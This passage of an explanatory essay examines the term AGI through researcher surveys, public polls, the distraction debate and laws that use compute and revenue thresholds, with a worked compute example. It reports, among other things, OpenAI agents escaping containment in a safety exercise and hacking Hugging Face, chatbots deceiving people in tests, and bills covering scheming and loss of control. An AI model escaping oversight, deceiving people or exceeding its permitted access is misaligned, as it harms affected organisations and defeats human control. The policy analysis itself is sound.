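Changing the term did not settle the definition. The 2025 statement describes a system that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the accompanying press release says "most". The second threshold is much easier to reach, so a law based on it would apply sooner.

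### What AI researchers estimated

The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In late 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The survey went to about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence.

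| Cause or outcome in the question | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| the same, from human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| the same, from "future AI advances" within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

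Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction (people could also use it to fight a war), so the probability in the second row should be no higher than the one in the first. But the second median was twice the first, as it was in the 2022 survey, probably because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance varied from 38% to 51% between the questions. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment with a larger effect, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects) differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. The 5% figure is therefore better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the risk than that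 they put it at 5% instead of 0.5%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the survey soon after the headlines appeared. One worry is that people who fear AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Its best reply is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines, since they had no obvious reason to join a survey to sound an alarm. This resolves most of the worry about bias, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question.

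Whom you ask can matter far more than how you word the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the first question to people attending a talk about existential risk at Harvard, who are not a typical group. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In the later journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues add that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates.

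### What the public thinks

In a 2018 survey, Americans gave "harmful consequences of AI" a 45% chance on average. This tied it with synthetic biology as the least likely of 15 global risks, according to results reproduced in GovAI's *Appendix C*.

Recent polls show more unease. In spring 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 American citizens which words described "how you feel about advances in artificial intelligence (AI)", allowing several answers. 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, although it had been 40% in 2023. *AGI imagined*, a paper from September 2026, predicts that people will see less risk in AI as it becomes familiar, provided the dangers don't materialise. So far that has not happened. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*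 (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened.

In a poll question, "AI" may mean a chatbot to one respondent and a killer robot to another. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) tried to avoid this problem. Before asking 2,000 adults for their opinions, the pollsters described two kinds of AI, using new names in place of AGI and superintelligence: "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% said companies should develop it only after confirming that people could control it and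 make it safe.

The institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, told respondents that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in "months or even weeks". It also described the potential benefits as enormous, so the wording was not entirely one-sided. Max Tegmark's summary, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", goes further than the data. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, but the full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), lists 16% of adults as content with either that pace or normal business processes, and another 16% as ambivalent.

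In the full report, two-thirds of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and about 23% called it a bad one. Some of that 23% may have believed the risk was imaginary, but others probably overlooked the word "not".

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Attention, money and officials' time are limited, so spending them on machines that do not exist leaves less for people whom existing systems have wrongly accused, underpaid or impersonated. Companies might welcome the focus on future machines, since a rule about them costs nothing today. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors made a version of this argument about the pause letter, although the letter cited their paper on language models. They agreed with some of its recommendations but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. In June 2023 the editors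 of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply that defends discussion of existential risk.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments in 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote all the items in the style of The New York Times so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was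 of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Capability ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was too small to distinguish from chance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

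One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, partly to check such results, and the difference disappeared.

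This is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away. They could rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce, or a foundation with one grant to award, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. Testing that view would require comparing how regulators, newspapers and funders divided their time and money before and after 2023.

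AI researchers also seem able to worry about extinction and other harms at the same time. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Extinction also isn't so gripping a subject that it crowds out others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the least effective theme in every demographic group, while threats to jobs and children worked best.

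Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings distract people. Promises can distract them too, perhaps more effectively, because they give people a reason to leave a problem alone. Hanna and Bender cite Eric Schmidt, who said that we shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. A government that believed this would have a reason to postpone action on emissions, whereas believing in a risk of extinction gives no one a similar reason to ignore biased software.

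### Does the label change how dangerous AI seems?

The Future of Life Institute's poll comes close to testing whether the name affects perceived risk, since the same people answered questions about expert-level and superhuman AI. 17% said that expert-level AI should never be developed, compared with 30% for superhuman AI. But the two kinds of AI had different descriptions as well as different names, so the descriptions alone may explain the extra opposition.

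*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments in which people read about a fictional AI called Corion. Describing it as autonomous raised the perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did. This suggests that people respond to what they think a system can do on its own. The term "AGI" doesn't specify how autonomous a system is, so it might frighten someone who takes it to mean an independent agent and leave someone else unmoved.

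No published experiment appears to have tested whether the word "AGI" itself alarms or reassures the public, so claims that it does are guesses. An inexpensive survey could test this by giving everyone the same description of a system, calling it "AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence" at random, and asking how dangerous it is. Wording does affect answers about AI in general. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether "products and services using artificial intelligence" had more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans were almost evenly split. Pew asked whether Americans were more concerned or excited, and concern led by five to one.

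### Warnings from the people selling the product

By adopting AGI as a business goal, companies made its dangers easier to raise in a boardroom. A director who asked about human extinction in 2010 would have seemed eccentric. After May 2023, directors and employees could cite a statement on the risk signed by the heads of three leading laboratories, and employees could do so without risking ridicule. By 2026 the subject appeared in Anthropic's prospectus. The Center for AI Safety said it wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that people would share a concern and know that others shared it. This is the standard remedy for pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge how many others share their view. Language researchers may not have needed it, since those surveyed in 2022 had guessed almost exactly how many colleagues feared a catastrophe, but politicians and investors knew much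 less about what experts thought.

The executives' signatures also carried weight because signing seemed to go against their interests. Regulators, and anyone who later sues, can quote an executive who says that a product could end humanity. Tobacco companies, by contrast, did not volunteer that cigarettes might kill people.

The warnings can be read as advertising because they also make the product sound powerful. The extinction statement named no company, proposed no rule and set no date, so it committed the signatories to very little, and they went on building. Musk founded xAI to develop AGI in March 2023, according to Goldman, the same month he called for a pause. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that investors who present themselves as guardians of humanity's future can describe an extreme gamble as a moral duty. A laboratory can then cite the danger as its reason for building AGI first.

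The advertising theory fits the order of events poorly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler account, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry. The theory also cannot explain the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who were not selling a model, or from Bostrom, who argued that AI posed an existential risk when there was no product to promote.

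A fairer test of a warning is whether the people who give it also support measures that go against their own interests. By this test, the executives' signatures of 2023 are weak evidence of danger. The 2025 statement is stronger evidence, because its supporters asked for a prohibition and the companies that would have to obey it did not sign. Doubts about a company's motives are a good reason to discount what its chief executive says, but not what an independent scientist says about the same technology. Newspaper readers have trouble separating the two because they see both under the same headline.

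When companies began to drop the term "AGI" in 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Goldman that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous", because some companies were still trying to build systems smarter than any human.

### Dangers that arrive before AGI

If people expect the danger to begin with AGI, they may relax until someone announces it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that increasingly capable systems could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or reasoning in a fully general way. A program that helped a terrorist design a virus would not need to be good at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

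Other dangers may build up slowly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing AI systems, besides the harm they already do, can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods weaken trust in public institutions, a government may handle the next pandemic or nuclear crisis worse. On this view, present harms and existential risk partly overlap, so attention to one need not come at the expense of the other.

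Small risks also add up. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has about an 18% chance of happening over twenty years ($1-0.99^{20}\approx0.18$), though it may not look urgent in any single year. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the main misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

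An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid accounts of how AGI might go wrong make it easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Specialists' priorities fit this view. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for the years to 2030. The top three, none of which requires AGI, were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

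Some dangers depend on a threshold. AI systems that could do AI research without help might improve faster than people could check them, and it would be reasonable to demand stronger precautions before that point. But evaluators can test for this specific ability, and a system might have it and still fall short of AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because of its poor long-term memory.

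## How the word entered law and policy

When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union imposed a duty on a company because it had built AGI. Both had laws about the most capable AI models, and OpenAI had to comply with them, but legislators had based those laws on computing power, revenue and specific dangers. American politicians used "AGI" mostly when they wanted officials to study the technology or beat China to it.

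### Why legal duties need a different word

AGI is a poor legal threshold, because a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it and a judge needs to be able to settle the matter afterwards. Astra plausibly qualifies as AGI under DeepMind's definition but probably doesn't under that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Legislators could write one definition into law, but they would also need an agreed list of tasks and rules for testing. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it, and a developer that wanted to avoid a legal duty would submit the lowest result.

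A law could instead take effect when a company announces AGI, but a company that would face new duties would then have a reason never to announce it. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft had a similar weakness, except that it gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI.

Vague wording is most problematic in criminal law, because the US Constitution requires criminal statutes to be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for certain crimes. That part covered crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", and judges had failed for years to agree on which crimes qualified.

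Vague wording can work when regulators or courts can make it more precise. The EU's AI Act defines its main category for models like those behind ChatGPT, the "general-purpose AI model", in terms that could be read as a loose definition of AGI. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition doesn't compare models with humans, so a model can qualify even if most people are better than it at most things. European officials also added numerical criteria, so developers seldom have to argue about what "significant" means.

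### Operations and revenue

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, images or video. The developer of such a model must write technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

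The AI Act imposes heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. This standard rises as the field improves. The Act presumes that a model meets it if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than this figure suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

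California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which take more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who develops one must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

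California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It lists the ways a model might contribute, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law does not use the term "AGI", though it regulates loss of control, which writers on AGI had worried about for decades.

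New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds for computing operations and revenue but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct it.

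Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes $6\times(5\times10^{11})\times(3\times10^{13})=9\times10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk but just below California's. The company then improves the model through trial and error on programming problems, which takes another $2\times10^{25}$ operations. The total is now $1.1\times10^{26}$, so California's law applies.

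| Model and developer | Operations | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $6.3\times10^{24}$ | basic duties | none | none |
| 500 billion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | $9\times10^{25}$ | basic and systemic-risk duties | none | none |
| the same model after more training; revenue of $200 million | $1.1\times10^{26}$ | basic and systemic-risk duties | release report and incident reports | no duty to publish a safety plan |
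| the same model after more training; revenue of $20 billion | $1.1\times10^{26}$ | basic and systemic-risk duties | the same, plus a published safety plan | published safety plan and incident reports |

The developer in the first row could advertise its model as the world's first AGI without taking on any of the duties in the other rows, while the developer in the last row would still have all of them if it called its model an office assistant. A company can move from the third row to the fourth because its sales have grown, even if its model hasn't changed.

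### What a count of operations misses

Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before they start it, and an auditor can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Those are advantages over a test for AGI. But the figure is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would need only $10^{25}$ in about 27 months, so a developer could match it without reaching California's threshold.

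Governor Gavin Newsom argued in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one. The laws partly allow for this, since the Commission can change the European thresholds and a California agency must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year.

The Trump administration's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to test a dangerous ability directly by developing a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that is very good at hacking would qualify regardless of its size, and the order doesn't mention AGI.

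Companies can't look up a classified threshold, but this drawback is tolerable because the scheme is voluntary. Developers may ask whether a model is covered, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". If the same benchmark triggered fines, companies could reasonably complain that they couldn't tell what the law required.

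### The official reviews of Astra

OpenAI put Astra through this voluntary review before the launch. Constantin reports that Brockman told reporters the government had asked for no changes. Al Bayan's *ألتمان* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called government oversight of AI models increasingly important. The order's test for whether a model is covered concerns hacking, so the government's response is not evidence about whether Astra was AGI. The limits on the release also concerned hacking. OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy, and it blocked the most advanced cyber abilities in both versions.

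In California, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI may have broken state law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, eleven days after the launch. It is only an allegation, but a judge could decide it by comparing OpenAI's published promises with its actions, without needing an opinion about AGI.

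The European Commission had gained its enforcement powers a month earlier, on 2 August. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. But Constantin points out that it can evaluate a model only once the model is on the market, so Europe had no equivalent of the American check before release. (The Commission had arranged access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June by agreement with the company, two months before it could have insisted.)

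Martino Lena also describes a problem that better thresholds would not fix. Developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Counting operations identifies which companies must assess their risks, but does little to define how good the assessment has to be. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

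The same reviews would have applied if Brockman had called Astra a modest upgrade. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan to ban superintelligent AI on the day Astra launched, but the timing seems to be a coincidence, since he had a better argument for a ban than anything Brockman said. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), his announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

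### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most prominent official use of the term AGI came in November 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made AGI the subject of the first recommendation in its annual report. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The program would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and a defence rating that would put their orders for supplies ahead of other customers'.

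The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people in every domain would meet the first standard but not the second, which describes superintelligence. Congress could have paid for the contracts without noticing the difference. But while the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, someone would eventually have had to decide whether this programme had succeeded.

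Critics of the proposal were more worried about how China would react. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a rival that saw such a project coming might sabotage it before it finished. Congress did not adopt the recommendation. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he also compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

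### The Pentagon's committee

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior defence officials. The text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), defines AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The words "with the potential to" make this very broad, since an enthusiast could claim that potential for almost any large language model. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the system must match.

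Congress included a version of the committee in the annual defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that legislators like to attach AI proposals to this act because it is one of the few bills Congress must pass every year. The committee was by then called the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", but its members still had to examine AGI and the technologies that could lead to it, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The law required the defence secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026. The committee must also meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI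 laws.

A loose definition does little harm here, because if officials interpret AGI too broadly, they will write a longer report and nobody will be fined. The new name was also sensible, since the Pentagon needs to plan for very capable AI whether or not anyone calls it AGI. The older term is still in use. In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the Pentagon in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, published by the House Rules Committee.

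### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

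According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill's definition of "artificial superintelligence" includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The bill's text also includes the capacity for a system to modify itself in ways that could plausibly defeat human control. There is no standard test for any of these, but a developer would not need one to know whether the law applied to it, because the duty to submit a model depends on whether its training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. Officials would use the concept of superintelligence when they assessed how close the tested systems were to it and considered what Congress should do, with nationalisation among the options.

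Hawley and Blumenthal thus used the number to decide who must act and the vague word to tell officials what to look for. The bill also covers "scheming behavior" and loss of control as incidents in their own right, so the programme could respond to a dangerous model that nobody would call superintelligent.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 bases a prohibition on the term "artificial superintelligence". Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to any system that thinks at least as well as people do in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". People who broke the law could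 go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

By most researchers' standards, the first part describes AGI or something less, because a system only has to match people, and the summary does not specify which people. Requiring "a broad range" of tasks is also less demanding than DeepMind's requirement of "most" tasks. Astra would very probably qualify, and a prosecutor could reasonably argue that several earlier models do too. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the ban as covering AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", a narrower rule than the one the sponsors wrote.

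The second part is closer to the danger that worries Sanders, though "undermining" a government is much easier than overthrowing one. Testers could not safely let a system try to disempower humanity, so they would have to infer the ability from smaller tests. The bill's sponsors do not say in their summary how much evidence would be enough.

The bill also prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design biological weapons. These traits are more useful than the main definition because evaluators already test for several of them, but the bill sets no numerical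 thresholds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is unclear whether a court would consider that "greatly" accelerating.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, correctly argues that the ban would cover AI already in use. The sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They might not see this as a flaw, because they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Whether that is true depends on how many useful systems have none of the six traits. Chatbots much weaker than Astra have deceived people in tests.

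The penalties make the vagueness worse because they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer could commit a crime by ignoring a serious risk that a system matched people across a broad range of tasks. A defence lawyer could cite *Johnson* to argue that this standard is too vague. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would be less open to such objections. However, the original bill uses that phrase only once and does not define it, so the drafters would still have to write a definition.

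Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed. Lawmakers in Britain have made a similar attempt. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in both countries.

### General intelligence in Chinese

American arguments for a race with China rest partly on what China is trying to build, which is harder to judge because the usual Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary large language model. *Tongyong* suggests wide use more than high intelligence, and is the word for "General" in the Chinese names of General Motors and General Electric. Chinese writers also use the full phrase for the general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, which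 the law's drafters did not mean as AGI.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI and to preventing its risks. English-language writers translated the term as both "AGI" and "general-purpose AI". China's leaders had endorsed OpenAI's goal if they meant AGI, but had responded to ChatGPT with unremarkable industrial policy if they meant general-purpose AI.

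The measures that followed are better evidence of what officials meant than the phrase itself. A month later, Beijing's city government published a plan to promote *tongyong* AI. Most of it dealt with computing power, training data, large models and their use in areas such as medicine, finance and public services, which suggests that *tongyong* meant "general-purpose". But the plan also encouraged research on robots and brain-inspired systems as new routes to general intelligence, so the officials may have wanted both. In August 2025 the national government's "AI Plus" plan emphasised getting AI into as much of the economy as possible.

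Some people in China certainly mean AGI. Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California for Beijing in 2020, runs an institute devoted to it. In 2023 he urged China to give AGI the priority it once gave its atomic bomb, missile and satellite programmes. His proposal resembled the American commission's, and he too was an adviser with no power to carry it out. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also named AGI as their goal.

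Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China commission, told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. This was a fair description of some Chinese companies and researchers, but the translation of an ambiguous phrase wasn't enough to show that the government was doing the same. Its published plans pointed more towards adopting AI, though they can't rule out a secret AGI programme.

### The race and the risks

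Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype about AGI displaces democratic oversight and makes regulation seem obsolete. There is some support for this in Washington. In its recommendation, the US-China commission asked for money and priority supplies, not safety rules. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary about the Pentagon's new committee and stressed its importance for competition with China (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call reported. He had decided to call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, so the term as he uses it no longer refers to any particular level of ability.

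But American politicians did not need the idea of AGI to see AI as a race. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls the armed forces' adoption of commercial AI "a race", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Trump's June order uses the phrase "global AI dominance" and rejects burdensome regulation without mentioning AGI. The word gave this rivalry a goal, which may have made it feel more urgent, but the rivalry and the dislike of regulation already existed.

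The opposite claim is that talk of AGI and superintelligence got Congress to take severe risks seriously. The best evidence for this is in the bills. A draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the open letters of 2023 and 2025 in its findings. Representative Brad Sherman developed another bill in consultation with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sherman complained in the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* (Office of Rep. Sherman) that the industry was doing virtually nothing about "truly catastrophic risks". Either bill would be hard to imagine if researchers were still embarrassed to discuss machines smarter than people. However, neither has become law, and California and the EU used other terms when they dealt with loss of control.

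The clearest change of policy came from what one model could do. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's rule that developers must report safety tests of their largest models to the government. Seventeen months later he signed an order bringing back a voluntary form of review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the concern that Anthropic's Mythos had caused in Washington and Brussels since April, and the order's emphasis on hacking suggests this concern shaped it. The administration was hostile to regulation and had heard about AGI for more than a year without doing anything similar.

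The race and the warnings are also both based on the premise that very capable AI would give enormous power to whoever built it first. People who believe the builder could control it have a reason to hurry, while those who doubt this have a reason to want an agreement with China, because a country would gain nothing by being first to build a machine it couldn't control. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a ban, and Representative Ro Khanna called for "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would need thresholds that both governments could verify. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and estimate how many operations they had performed, but they could not check it for AGI.
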